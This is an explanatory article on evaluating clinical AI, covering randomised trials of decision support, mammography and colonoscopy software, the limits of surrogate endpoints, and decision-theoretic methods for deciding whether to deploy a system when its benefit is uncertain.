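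Finally, clinicians often did not follow the advice in full. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them, and as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 4%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered 71.6% of these decisions unjustified. Clinicians followed all or none of the advice in only 427 cases, so at least 289 of the 716 unjustified decisions must have been to follow only part of it.

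This suggests that the tool could do more if clinicians took more of its advice, but the trial cannot show how much more. The panel judged the advice from records, which may leave out things the clinician knew, such as that a patient couldn't afford a test or that the pharmacy had run out of a drug. The review also covered only cases in which the tool raised a red alert, so it would have missed any dangerous prescription that the tool wrongly marked green.

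During the study of notes, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen levels died after AI Consult repeatedly recommended checking the child's breathing and giving oxygen. Penda could not establish whether the clinician saw the warnings, which were not reliably visible at that stage. In the control group, where the tool ran without showing clinicians its advice, a young adult with chest pain died after it had flagged the need for closer examination. Neither case proves that following the advice would have saved the patient.

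AI Consult's language model cost about four US cents per patient, not counting the cost of building and maintaining the system. Spending on antibiotics was 15 cents lower per patient with the tool (95% confidence interval 4 to 25 cents). That difference matters to a clinic deciding whether to adopt the tool on an inconclusive result, but the researchers chose this analysis after the trial.

### An ECG alert and deaths within 90 days

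An effect on survival is easier to detect in hospitals because more patients die there. In a trial of 15,965 hospital patients in Taiwan, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested software that reads a patient's electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and warns the doctor if it predicts a high risk of death. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues, 2026) reports that 3.6% of patients in the alert group died within 90 days, compared with 4.3% in the control group, or seven fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates of death over time, was 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99), so the data are compatible with anything from a large benefit to almost none.

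Among patients whose ECGs the software classed as high risk, the hazard ratio was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.90). An effect concentrated in this group makes sense, because doctors received warnings only about these patients. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have high-risk ECGs, and that without alerts 20 of them would die, along with 23 of the other 900. If the alerts cut deaths by 31% in the high-risk group and change nothing for anyone else, total deaths fall from 43 to about 37, close to the difference the trial found.

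Lin and colleagues reported that high-risk patients received more intensive care when their doctors got the alert. This makes a real effect more plausible, but does not show which treatments prevented deaths. A hospital without spare intensive care beds or heart specialists might be unable to act on the same warnings. Doctors knew when they had received an alert, but this could not affect how deaths were counted.

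A result this close to the limit of statistical significance needs repeating. Ong and colleagues searched for cardiovascular AI trials up to April 2026, and their review contains no second trial with death as its main outcome. In one of the review's other ECG trials, in the United States, the software increased the share of patients found to have a weak heart (2.1% against 1.6%). In another, in Taiwan, it shortened the time to emergency treatment for a heart attack by 14 minutes. These results make it more believable that ECG software can change care, but they do not show whether it saves lives.

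A few other randomised trials measured patient outcomes. Among 21,603 people with stroke in China, those treated at hospitals with AI decision support had fewer strokes, heart attacks and vascular deaths over three months (hazard ratio 0.74, 0.58 to 0.93). Taj and colleagues describe a trial of a sepsis alert that also notified a pharmacist, in 598 patients at a US emergency department. Patients in the alert group received antibiotics after 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours without the alert, and spent 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5. Unlike the studies of TREWS and COMPOSER, this trial was randomised, but it was small and limited to a single centre.

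Some large trials have also had null results. In a UK trial covering about 1.55 million patients, giving general practices AI stethoscopes and training did not significantly change the number of new heart failure diagnoses (rate ratio 0.94, 0.86 to 1.02).

### How reviews count successes

Most trials in two 2026 reviews of clinical AI had positive results, but the share of positive trials is not the probability that an AI system helps patients. Ceccarelli and colleagues classed 40 of 54 randomised trials (74%) as positive, and Ong and colleagues found a significant benefit on the main outcome in 22 of 31 cardiovascular trials (71%).

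Such tallies depend heavily on the choice of endpoint. One of the positive trials in Ceccarelli and colleagues' review tested software that prompts clinicians to add missing diagnoses to patients' records. Clinicians added 4.6 times as many, but the quality of care did not measurably improve. In another, users of an exercise app rated their satisfaction at 4.0 with AI and 3.73 without it. The Penda trial would count as neutral because its main outcome was treatment failure, but it would have counted as positive if its researchers had chosen the quality of notes instead.

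Poorly run trials are a less convincing explanation for the high share of successes. Ceccarelli and colleagues rated 16 trials at low risk of bias and classed 13 of them as positive. But a low risk of bias means only that a trial probably measured its chosen outcome fairly, whether or not that outcome matters to patients. Only two of the 54 trials had death as their main outcome. One was the Taiwanese ECG trial. The other reported 38% lower odds of death within 30 days among 6,848 emergency patients with pneumonia, but the reviewers rated it at high risk of bias.

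Classifying a trial also takes judgement. Ceccarelli and colleagues considered the size of the effect and the trial authors' interpretation as well as statistical significance, so a favourable discussion section could influence the count. Two of the trials they reviewed set out to show that AI was no worse than existing care, and both succeeded. The reviewers classed the one on planning radiation treatment for prostate cancer as positive and the one on coaching people at risk of diabetes as neutral. Their own table lists 39 positive trials, not 40.

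In 12 of the 54 trials, the control group received no intervention or went on a waiting list. When people using a chatbot do better than people on a waiting list, the reason may be regular contact, which a simple reminder service could also provide.

Publication bias can raise the share of successes further. Suppose researchers run 100 trials and 40 show a significant benefit. If they publish 90% of those and only 25% of the rest, a reviewer will find 36 positive trials and 15 others, a success rate of 71% instead of 40%. Ong and colleagues did not formally test for publication bias because they had too few trials of any one outcome. Ceccarelli and colleagues excluded preprints and conference abstracts, where some disappointing results may remain. Nobody knows how many unpublished trials are missing from either review.

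Pooling results avoids some of the problems of counting trials, because larger trials get more weight, but it doesn't help much when there are few trials. Ong and colleagues reported a 26% reduction in major cardiovascular events from three trials, and leaving out any one of them made the result statistically non-significant.

Ong and colleagues found only three trials whose main outcome was death, a new vascular event or the return of a heart rhythm disorder, and all three reported a benefit. These published results are encouraging, but the trials tested different systems in different conditions, so we can infer little from them about whether another system will work.

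### Preparing patients for appointments

Chatbots used by patients pose similar measurement problems. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Google researchers Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot that helps people prepare for a medical appointment. It asks about their situation, explains what to expect and helps them list questions for the clinician. The control group used a chatbot built on the same language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with only basic instructions.

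In surveys straight after the conversation, 73.8% of those who used the structured chatbot felt prepared, compared with 57.0% of the control group. More also felt confident about what to ask (81.4% against 67.1%). Clinicians who reviewed a sample of the conversations rated 67.2% of the structured ones and 50.6% of the others as comprehensive throughout. Safety ratings were similar.

None of these is a health outcome. Only 59 of the people who answered a second survey, sent after 14 days, had seen a clinician, and about 70% of those in each group had raised the topics they had prepared. The trial did not measure whether clinicians made better diagnoses or patients recovered faster. It also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether either version is better than writing a list on paper.

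Randomisation protects this comparison from bias less than readers might expect from the design. The researchers randomly assigned 5,960 people to the three versions tested, two of them structured, but most never started a conversation, and the analysis included only 802. Of those who did start one, the researchers kept 50% in the structured chatbot groups and 42% in the control group. Most exclusions were for conversations that were empty or unrelated to health. The remaining groups may therefore have differed before anyone answered a survey.

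The patients' ratings did not correlate significantly with the clinicians' ratings of the same conversations, so how prepared patients feel is a doubtful measure of clinical quality.

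## Randomised trials of detection and screening

Most trials of AI in cancer screening measure how much disease doctors find with the software, which is a surrogate endpoint for patients' health. Finding a cancer sooner helps if treatment works better early than late. It makes no difference if treatment would have worked just as well later or failed either way, and it does harm if the cancer would never have caused trouble.

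Overdiagnosis means detecting a condition that would never have harmed the patient. Some cancers, for example, grow so slowly that the person dies of something else first. Doctors can't tell which cancers these are, so they offer surgery, radiotherapy or drugs to nearly everyone diagnosed, and overdiagnosed patients usually believe that screening saved their lives.

Lead time is the time by which screening brings a diagnosis forward. Suppose a patient will die of cancer at 70 whatever doctors do. If symptoms lead to a diagnosis at 67, the patient lives three years after diagnosis. If screening finds the cancer at 64, the patient lives six years after diagnosis but still dies at 70.

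An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening. Some are cancers that the reader missed, so better reading should reduce their number.

All these measures can improve without anyone living longer. Suppose a programme screens 10,000 people, and AI raises the number of cancers found from 50 to 65. Ten of the extra 15 would otherwise have caused symptoms before the next screening, and treating them then would have worked just as well. The other five would never have caused symptoms.

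| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 50 | 65 |
| Interval cancers | 10 | 0 |
| All cancers diagnosed | 60 | 65 |
| Deaths from cancer | 12 | 12 |
| Patients with cancer who survive it | 80% | 82% |

Detection rises by 30%, interval cancers disappear and the survival rate increases, but the same 12 people die and five others undergo cancer treatment that does not benefit them. If earlier treatment had instead saved two of the 12, the first three rows would be identical.

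### Older computer-aided mammography

In 1998 the FDA approved the first computer-aided detection system for mammograms, which marked suspicious areas for the radiologist to check. Early studies found that it marked many cancers that radiologists had missed on earlier mammograms. Medicare began to pay extra for its use, and by 2008 US radiologists were using such software for about three in four screening mammograms of Medicare patients.

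The large studies came after the software had spread. *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography* (Fenton and colleagues, 2007) examined 429,345 mammograms from 43 US facilities, seven of which introduced the software during the study. At those seven, the share of women without cancer who got a clear result fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, and biopsies rose by about a fifth. The share of cancers found rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, though that rise could be due to chance. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman and colleagues, 2015) compared about 496,000 mammograms read with the software and 130,000 read without it. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms with or without the software.

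These comparisons were not randomised, but they were large and showed little of the gain that Medicare was paying for. The software looked better as a replacement for a second reader, which Gilbert and colleagues (2008) tested in England, where two people read each mammogram. One reader with the software found 198 of 227 cancers and two readers found 199, though the single reader called back slightly more women (3.9% against 3.4%).

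### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, the first randomised trial of modern AI in mammography, began in Sweden in 2021. It assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, about 7% of the total, and one radiologist read the rest. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, and radiologists were told to display the marks only after reading the image themselves.

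Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) later reported the main outcome, interval cancers over the following two years, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. The table combines both sets of results, with interval cancer counts from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

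| | AI-supported | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| All cancers | 420 | 355 |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group and found 29% more cancers per woman screened (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%). False alarms hardly changed, since 76 of the 83 additional recalls led to a cancer diagnosis. The radiologists kept false alarms low by recalling only 38.9% of the women whose mammograms the software had put in its highest-risk category. Most of them were experienced, and less experienced readers might follow the software more often and raise more false alarms.

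Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 had grown into surrounding tissue (invasive) and 23 had not (in situ). Some of the extra cancers were clearly worth finding. Radiologists found 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, in the AI group and six in the control group. They also found 12 more high-grade in situ cancers in the AI group than in the control group, but no more low-grade ones, which are the most likely to be harmless.

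The invasive cancers are more ambiguous. The largest increase was in grade I tumours, whose cells look the least abnormal and usually grow slowly. The AI group had 100 and the control group had 67, which accounts for 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers. The expert panel in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* considers it a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis that most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. But an overdiagnosed invasive cancer would usually be small and confined to the breast too, so these features can't distinguish benefit from overdiagnosis.

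### What the interval cancers show

MASAI's designers set out to show that AI-supported screening would not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. Gommers and colleagues found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper limit is below 1.20, so the trial met its target. This result is good evidence that a programme can cut its reading workload by almost half without missing many more cancers.

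News reports, including ecancer's, went further and said that AI reduced later diagnoses by 12%, but the data are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The AI group had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48) and fewer of an aggressive subtype (43 against 59). These differences are encouraging, but Gommers and colleagues present the counts as descriptive only.

AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers than the control group's screening, but only 11 fewer appeared over the next two years. The other 65 either would have surfaced later, perhaps at the next screening, or were overdiagnosed. Future screening rounds can help to tell them apart, because the control group's total should catch up as its own cancers grow large enough to see, unless the extra cancers were overdiagnosed.

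The same problem affects sensitivity, the share of cancers found at screening, which rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. If all 76 extra cancers had been harmless and interval cancers had stayed at 93, sensitivity would still have risen to 78.4% (338 of 431), although no woman would have benefited.

Better reading may also prevent only some interval cancers, because others were not visible at screening. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, by Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of 119 women with interval cancers and saw signs of cancer in only 31%. Better software does not necessarily help with the rest. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading of mammograms* compared an old and a new version of a commercial system. The new version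 gave its top score to more of the cancers found at screening (93.5% against 87.1%) but not to more of the interval cancers (44.5% against 45.0%).

### Mortality and overdiagnosis after MASAI

MASAI has reported no effect on deaths from breast cancer, and it is probably too small to detect one. If 10% of the 355 patients in the control group died of the disease within ten years, there would be about 36 deaths. Even a 25% fall, to 27 deaths, could easily be due to chance.

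The number of large tumours is a better guide to mortality than the number of cancers. Counting both screen-detected and interval cancers, the AI group had 82 tumours that were larger than 20 mm or otherwise locally advanced, and the control group had 96, a ratio of 0.85 (95% confidence interval about 0.63 to 1.14). This is encouraging, but it doesn't yet show that AI-supported screening prevents advanced cancer.

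Nobody knows how many of the extra cancers are overdiagnosed, and estimates for ordinary mammography differ widely. The UK's Independent Breast Screening Review put overdiagnosis at 19% of the cancers diagnosed in women invited to screening, or 129 per 10,000 women, according to AuntMinnie's *U.K. panel seeks to end confusion on breast screening*. AuntMinnie also reported a later study of more than 57,000 women in the UK programme, which estimated overdiagnosis at 3.7% of screen-detected cancers, or about 30 per 10,000 women. The percentages have different denominators, but the rates per woman still differ about fourfold.

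A much larger trial, the UK's Early Detection using Information Technology in Health (EDITH), has just begun recruiting and will invite nearly 700,000 women, according to The Cancer Letter's *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The trial's registry entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer in the UK breast screening programme* (2025), describes three groups. In the first, two people read each mammogram. In the second, AI replaces the second reader. In the third, AI decides whether one or two people read the mammogram. The trial randomly assigns each clinic one of these methods each day.

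EDITH's main outcomes are again detection and recall. Its designers took their threshold for a meaningful gain, one extra cancer detected per 1,000 women, from MASAI, so its first results could repeat MASAI's ambiguity on a larger scale. The later results should be more informative because the researchers will count interval cancers over three years and cancers found at the next screening, when a control group would catch up in the number found. But with 220,000 women per group and interval cancers as common as in MASAI, a true 12% reduction would have only about a 40% chance of reaching statistical significance. The longer interval between UK screenings will raise that chance because more interval cancers will accumulate.

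*AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustMRI, a smaller Swedish trial with an endpoint closer to what matters to patients. The trial invites women with a clear mammogram but an AI score in the top 6.9%, and randomly assigns participants to have an additional MRI scan or not. The main outcome is advanced breast cancer within 27 months, defined as an interval cancer, an invasive tumour larger than 15 mm or one that has spread to the lymph nodes. Harmless cancers that MRI finds early would raise a detection rate, but most will not count towards this outcome.

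### AI in colonoscopy

Doctors remove the polyps they find during a colonoscopy. Adenomas, a type of polyp, can turn into cancer over many years, so finding more of them could prevent cancers as well as lead to earlier diagnoses. But most small adenomas never become cancer, and removing those is a form of overdiagnosis.

The software reliably finds more adenomas in trials. *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* reports a 2024 analysis by Soleymanjahi and colleagues that pooled 44 randomised trials. The software raised the adenoma detection rate from 36.7% to 44.7%, and the average number of adenomas found per examination from 0.78 to 0.98. In trials where each patient had two examinations in a row, it reduced the share of adenomas that the first examination missed from 35.3% to 16.1%.

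Computer-aided detection may help less in ordinary practice. *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting of diagnostic, screening, and surveillance colonoscopy* reports a trial at seven hospitals in Europe and Canada in which experienced endoscopists had a detection rate of 38.4% with the software and 37.7% without it. But the trial had only 497 patients, and its results are also compatible with a gain of eight percentage points, so it does not contradict the pooled result. Gains also differ between products. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps*, an analysis of 48 trials, found relative gains of 15% for one system and 26% for another.

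Most of the extra adenomas are tiny. In an early Chinese trial of 1,058 patients, Wang and colleagues (2019) reported 262 adenomas with the software and 160 without it. Of the 102 extra adenomas, 83 (81%) were no larger than 5 mm. With the software, doctors also removed more than twice as many hyperplastic polyps (114 versus 52), which seldom become cancer.

Most of the extra adenomas found with AI are small, largely because small adenomas are so common. In one pooled analysis in *Artificial Intelligence Applied to Colonoscopy*, AI increased detection of adenomas of up to 5 mm by 69%, but also of those above 10 mm by 46%. The evidence is less clear for advanced adenomas, which are large or have other features that make cancer more likely. In one analysis in the same review, the odds of finding an advanced adenoma were 35% higher with AI, though that could be due to chance. In another, they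 were 30% lower. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Colorectal Cancer Screening* notes that most trials have been too small to detect a difference because advanced adenomas are much rarer.

No trial has shown that the software prevents bowel cancer, so researchers have used models to estimate the effect. Halvorsen and colleagues (2025) simulated ten years of follow-up in *Benefits, burden, and harms of computer aided polyp detection with artificial intelligence in colorectal cancer screening*. In the simulation, AI-assisted colonoscopy led to 11 fewer cancers, two fewer deaths from bowel cancer and 635 more surveillance colonoscopies (the repeat examinations that doctors recommend after finding certain polyps) per 10,000 people screened. That is about 58 more colonoscopies per cancer prevented and 318 per death prevented.

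An earlier model by Areia and colleagues (2022), which simulated Americans from age 50 to 100, was more favourable to AI. It estimated that screening would reduce bowel cancer deaths by 52.3% with AI, compared with 48.7% without it, and that AI would save money. A longer follow-up gives small adenomas more time to turn into cancer, so the estimated benefit depends heavily on assumptions about how often they do.

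### One body of evidence, three recommendations

In 2025 three guideline panels considered much the same trials, and two of them published the same modelled estimates.

- A panel convened by the *BMJ* made a weak recommendation against routine use.
- The American Gastroenterological Association made no recommendation in either direction.
- The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy made a weak recommendation in favour.

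The panels agreed that the software finds more adenomas. The American panel accepted that it raises the adenoma detection rate by about eight percentage points, and the detection rate for larger or otherwise higher-risk polyps by about two. It judged the evidence on cancer and death to be of very low certainty, and also weighed costs and the burden of surveillance.

The disagreement is partly about how to treat weak evidence. A panel that gives weight to detection itself, because finding polyps is the purpose of the examination, can recommend the software now, while one that counts only cancers and deaths sees a small, uncertain benefit and a more predictable burden.

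The panels also had to judge how many colonoscopies are worth doing to prevent one cancer. Each one requires a day of bowel preparation and usually time off work, and carries a small risk of bleeding or a perforated bowel. Someone who has watched a parent die of bowel cancer might accept 58 colonoscopies, spread over many people, to prevent one case. That number might seem too high to someone who dreads the procedure, or who is waiting months for a first colonoscopy because surveillance patients take up the appointments.

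### When to trust a surrogate endpoint

A surrogate endpoint is trustworthy if it lies on the causal path to the patient outcome, changing it has been shown to change that outcome, and the extra findings can do only limited harm.

Doctors learned from a trial of heart drugs that treating a predictor of death does not necessarily prevent death. Patients with frequent irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors gave them drugs that suppress these beats. In a randomised trial by Echt and colleagues (1991), two such drugs suppressed the beats, but 63 of 755 patients who took the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 who took a placebo.

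Detecting cancer or adenomas could plausibly improve outcomes, because treatment can only follow a diagnosis and removing an adenoma stops it from growing, but the evidence that changing detection rates does so is weaker than this reasoning. In *Adenoma Detection Rate and Risk of Colorectal Cancer and Death*, Corley and colleagues (2014) found that each additional percentage point in a doctor's detection rate was associated with a 3% lower risk that their patients would later develop an interval cancer. If the same held for AI, an eight-point gain would lower that risk by about 22%. But doctors with high detection rates may also clean the bowel more thoroughly, look longer and remove polyps more completely, and software that points out more tiny adenomas doesn't change those habits.

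Feng and colleagues (2024) examined 41 randomised trials of cancer screening to see whether those with a larger fall in late-stage cancer also had a larger fall in cancer deaths. The correlation was 0.70 for breast cancer and 0.39 for bowel cancer. Late-stage cancer is therefore a moderately good surrogate for cancer deaths in breast screening and a poor one in bowel screening. Neither correlation supports using the number of cancers found as a surrogate, which also rises with overdiagnosis.

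The potential harm from the extra findings is easier to estimate. In MASAI, false alarms barely rose. There were 65 excess cancers after two years, so that round of screening caused at most about 1.2 additional overdiagnoses per 1,000 women, or 2.2 at the upper end of the 95% confidence interval, though further rounds could add more.

In colonoscopy, the harm depends partly on rules that doctors can change. Mori and colleagues (2023) pooled nine trials and found that AI raised the share of patients who needed intensive surveillance from 8.4% to 11.3% under US guidelines, but only from 6.1% to 7.4% under European ones. Less intensive follow-up after the removal of tiny adenomas would reduce the burden while keeping whatever protection their removal gives. It would not address the possible loss of unaided skill among endoscopists, which trials that compare examinations with and without the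 software cannot detect. If doctors in the control group have come to rely on the software, their loss of skill may make it look more beneficial in these trials.

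## The arithmetic of deciding under uncertain benefit

A hospital has to decide how to treat today's patients before it can be certain that a new system would help them, and treating them without the system is also a choice. Decision theory offers ways to make that choice. Most require a probability that the system will help, but one does not.

### The deployment threshold

Suppose an alert averts 3 bad outcomes (deaths, say) per 1,000 patients in some hospitals and causes 6 per 1,000 in others, perhaps because staff there have no time to check its advice. A hospital that doesn't know which kind it is gives itself a probability *p* of being one the alert helps. If *b* is the benefit and *h* the harm, the expected number of bad outcomes averted is:

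*p* × *b* − (1 − *p*) × *h*

The expected result of using the alert is positive only if *p* is greater than *h*/(*b* + *h*), which here is 6/9, or 0.67. At a probability of 0.6, the alert is more likely to help than to harm, but its expected result is 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 6, a loss of 0.6 per 1,000 patients.

The system also costs money. Let *K* be its cost and *M* the value at stake, meaning what it would be worth to avert one bad outcome for every patient treated. Dividing *K* by *M* puts the cost in the same units as *b* and *h*, so the hospital should deploy the system only if:

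*p* > (*h* + *K*/*M*)/(*b* + *h*)

If the hospital treats 10,000 patients a year and values preventing each bad outcome at $20,000, *M* is $200 million. A price of $100,000 a year is then equivalent to 0.5 bad outcomes per 1,000 patients, and the threshold rises from 0.67 to 0.72. A health service choosing for many similar hospitals can use the same formula, with *p* as the share of hospitals where the alert helps.

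*Deriving a Deployment Threshold for Benefit and Harm in Clinical AI* (Mikkelsen, 2026) is the source of the formula and applies it to a correction to software that searches patient records. The example includes no patient outcomes. The correction improved the ranking of search results in 6 of 13 configurations and worsened it in 7. The average improvement and the average decline were almost equal, so the threshold was about 0.50. The correction's cost barely affected the threshold, because it was only €1,468 over five years, against a modelled €344 million at stake. The €344 million depends on illustrative assumptions, but a low price clearly doesn't make a system low-risk.

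The calculation so far gives equal weight to bad outcomes caused and bad outcomes averted. A hospital that gives twice as much weight to the outcomes it causes would need a probability of 12/15, or 0.80, while one that gives them half as much weight would need 0.50. Two hospitals could therefore accept the same evidence and reach opposite decisions. In Mikkelsen's case, the threshold ranged from 0.20 when benefit counted four times as much as harm to 0.80 when it counted a quarter as much.

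### Testing locally before use

A hospital may not be able to find *p* in published research. Mikkelsen examined descriptions of 55 clinical systems that search records and found that nobody had evaluated any of them with the correction. Most descriptions also left out technical details that might have helped readers predict its effect. Even knowing the underlying model was not enough, because the correction helped or hurt one model depending on the team's setup and the length of the documents.

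The alternative is to measure the effect locally and deploy the system only if the result is favourable. Suppose a local test correctly identifies 90% of the hospitals the alert would help (its sensitivity) and 90% of those it would harm (its specificity). If the alert has a 0.6 probability of helping a given hospital, the expected benefit is 0.6 × 0.9 × 3, or 1.62 per 1,000 patients. The expected harm, from hospitals that wrongly pass the test, is 0.4 × 0.1 × 6, or 0.24. Deploying without the test gives an expected loss of 0.6, while testing first gives an expected gain of 1.38. Perfect knowledge would give a gain of 0.6 × 3, or 1.8.

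Testing isn't always the best choice, even if it costs nothing. With these numbers, a hospital should reject the alert without testing if *p* is below 0.18, because too many of the favourable results would be wrong. If *p* is above 0.95, it should use the alert without testing, because an unfavourable result would probably be wrong.

A poor local test can be worse than none. Mikkelsen repeatedly drew small samples from 100 documents at each of two US medical centres to see how often a local test would give the right answer. With 10 documents, the test had a sensitivity of 69% and a specificity of only 33%, so the correction passed in about two-thirds of the cases where it did harm. In the alert example, a hospital that followed a test this poor would expect to lose 0.37 per 1,000 patients, whereas rejecting the alert would lose nothing. With 75 documents, specificity rose to 97%, but the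 samples came from only two collections, so 75 should not be taken as a general minimum.

A search engine can be tested on 75 documents, but testing an alert's effect on deaths can take thousands of patients. Suppose 20 in every 1,000 patients have the bad outcome without the alert, and the hospital gives the alert to a random half of its patients. It would need about 7,000 patients to tell, with about 90% accuracy, whether the alert leads to 3 fewer bad outcomes per 1,000 or 6 more. A hospital with 10,000 patients a year could finish in under nine months, but a small one would have to join with others or use process measures instead.

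### The value of information

The value of information is the expected result of deciding with the new information minus the expected result of the best decision available now. At a probability of 0.6, the best decision now is to reject the alert, which has an expected result of zero. Perfect knowledge is therefore worth 1.8 bad outcomes averted per 1,000 patients, and the 90% test is worth 1.38.

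| Probability that the alert helps | Best decision now | Expected gain now | Value of perfect knowledge | Value of the 90% test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Reject | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.60 | Reject | 0 | 1.80 | 1.38 |
| 0.67 | Either | 0 | 2.00 | 1.60 |
| 0.80 | Use | 1.20 | 1.20 | 0.84 |
| 0.99 | Use | 2.91 | 0.06 | 0 |

Information is worth most at the threshold, where the hospital is most likely to choose wrongly. It is worth nothing if no result could change the decision. A favourable result from a test as weak as the 10-document one would raise the probability only from 0.60 to 0.61, which is still below the threshold, so the hospital should reject the alert whatever the result. A favourable result from the 90% test would raise the probability to 0.93.

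The hospital must also subtract the test's expected harm to patients and its financial cost. In the 7,000-patient study, 3,500 people get an alert with an expected loss of 0.6 per 1,000, so the study causes an expected 2.1 bad outcomes. At a gain of 1.38 per 1,000 patients afterwards, the benefit offsets this harm after about 1,500 more patients.

These figures are only as reliable as the probability used to calculate them. Mikkelsen gives no value-of-information figure for the search correction because nobody knows how often real systems would benefit from it, so any figure would mostly reflect an invented probability.

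### Decision curve analysis

Once a hospital has a model that predicts risk, it must also decide which patients to act on. Decision curve analysis, which Vickers and Elkin introduced in 2006, judges a model by the consequences of acting on its predictions. It starts from a threshold probability *t*, the lowest risk at which a doctor or patient would want to act. For *n* patients:

net benefit = (true positives/*n*) − (false positives/*n*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

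True positives are patients the model flags who have the disease, and false positives are patients it flags who don't. The last term converts false positives into the same units as true positives. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) compares it to an exchange rate. A doctor who would do a prostate biopsy at a 10% risk of aggressive cancer, but not at a lower risk, treats a missed cancer as nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. A patient with young children might prefer a threshold below 10%, and a patient who dreads the procedure might prefer a higher one. Because preferences differ, a decision curve plots net benefit across a range of thresholds and compares the model with acting on everyone and acting on no one.

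According to *Decision curve analysis revisited*, the threshold equals the loss from treating someone without the disease divided by the sum of that loss and the profit from treating someone with it. This has the same form as *h*/(*b* + *h*), but the uncertainty is about whether a patient has the disease rather than how a hospital will respond to the system.

The University of Michigan's audit of the original Epic Sepsis Model provides enough data to calculate net benefit. The model alerted in 6,971 of 38,455 hospitalisations. Of those 6,971, 843 involved sepsis, and the model missed another 1,709 sepsis cases. The table gives net benefit per 1,000 hospitalisations. Acting on no one always has a net benefit of zero.

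| Threshold | False positives judged as bad as one missed case | Act on the alerts | Act on everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 13.5 | 17.2 |
| 10% | 9 | 4.2 | −37.4 |
| 20% | 4 | −17.9 | −167.0 |

Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none*, proves two rules that explain the pattern. Acting on a model's alerts is better than acting on no one only if the share of flagged patients who have the disease is above the threshold. In Michigan that share was 12.1%. Acting on the alerts is better than acting on everyone only if the share of unflagged patients who have the disease is below the threshold, and that share was 5.4%. The alerts were therefore the best of the three strategies only for thresholds between 5.4% and 12.1%. A threshold in or below that range is reasonable if acting means that a nurse spends two minutes at the bedside. But if it means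 starting strong antibiotics immediately, the threshold should probably be higher, and acting on every alert would do net harm.

The threshold also contains an assumption about how well treatment works. Vickers and colleagues give the example of a drug that prevents 10% of heart attacks and causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of the people who take it. The threshold is a 10% risk of heart attack, where benefit and harm balance. If the drug prevented 20% of heart attacks, the threshold would be 5%. Hoessly warns that net benefit becomes arbitrary when the threshold is not based on the real harms and benefits of the action.

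The formula also counts every true positive as a full benefit, even if staff would have treated the patient just as early without the model. If we count only the 183 flagged sepsis patients in Michigan who had not received timely antibiotics, the share of alerts that count as helpful falls from 12.1% to 2.6%, and acting on the alerts is worthwhile only for someone who would accept at least 37 unhelpful alerts for each helpful one. A decision curve can show that a model is better than treating everyone or no one, but a hospital also needs to know whether it is better than its own doctors and nurses.

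### Minimax regret

Some hospitals cannot justify any particular value of *p*, because the alert may be too new or their patients too unlike those in the studies. For such cases, the economist Charles Manski recommends minimax regret, which means choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is how much worse an option turns out than the best option would have in the same circumstances.

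If the hospital uses the alert and it proves harmful, the regret is 6 per 1,000 patients. If the hospital rejects the alert and it would have helped, the regret is 3 per 1,000. Minimax regret therefore favours rejection in an all-or-nothing choice.

| Decision | Regret if the alert helps | Regret if the alert harms | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use it for everyone | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Use it for no one | 3 | 0 | 3 |
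| Use it for a random third of patients | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Follow the 90% local test | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

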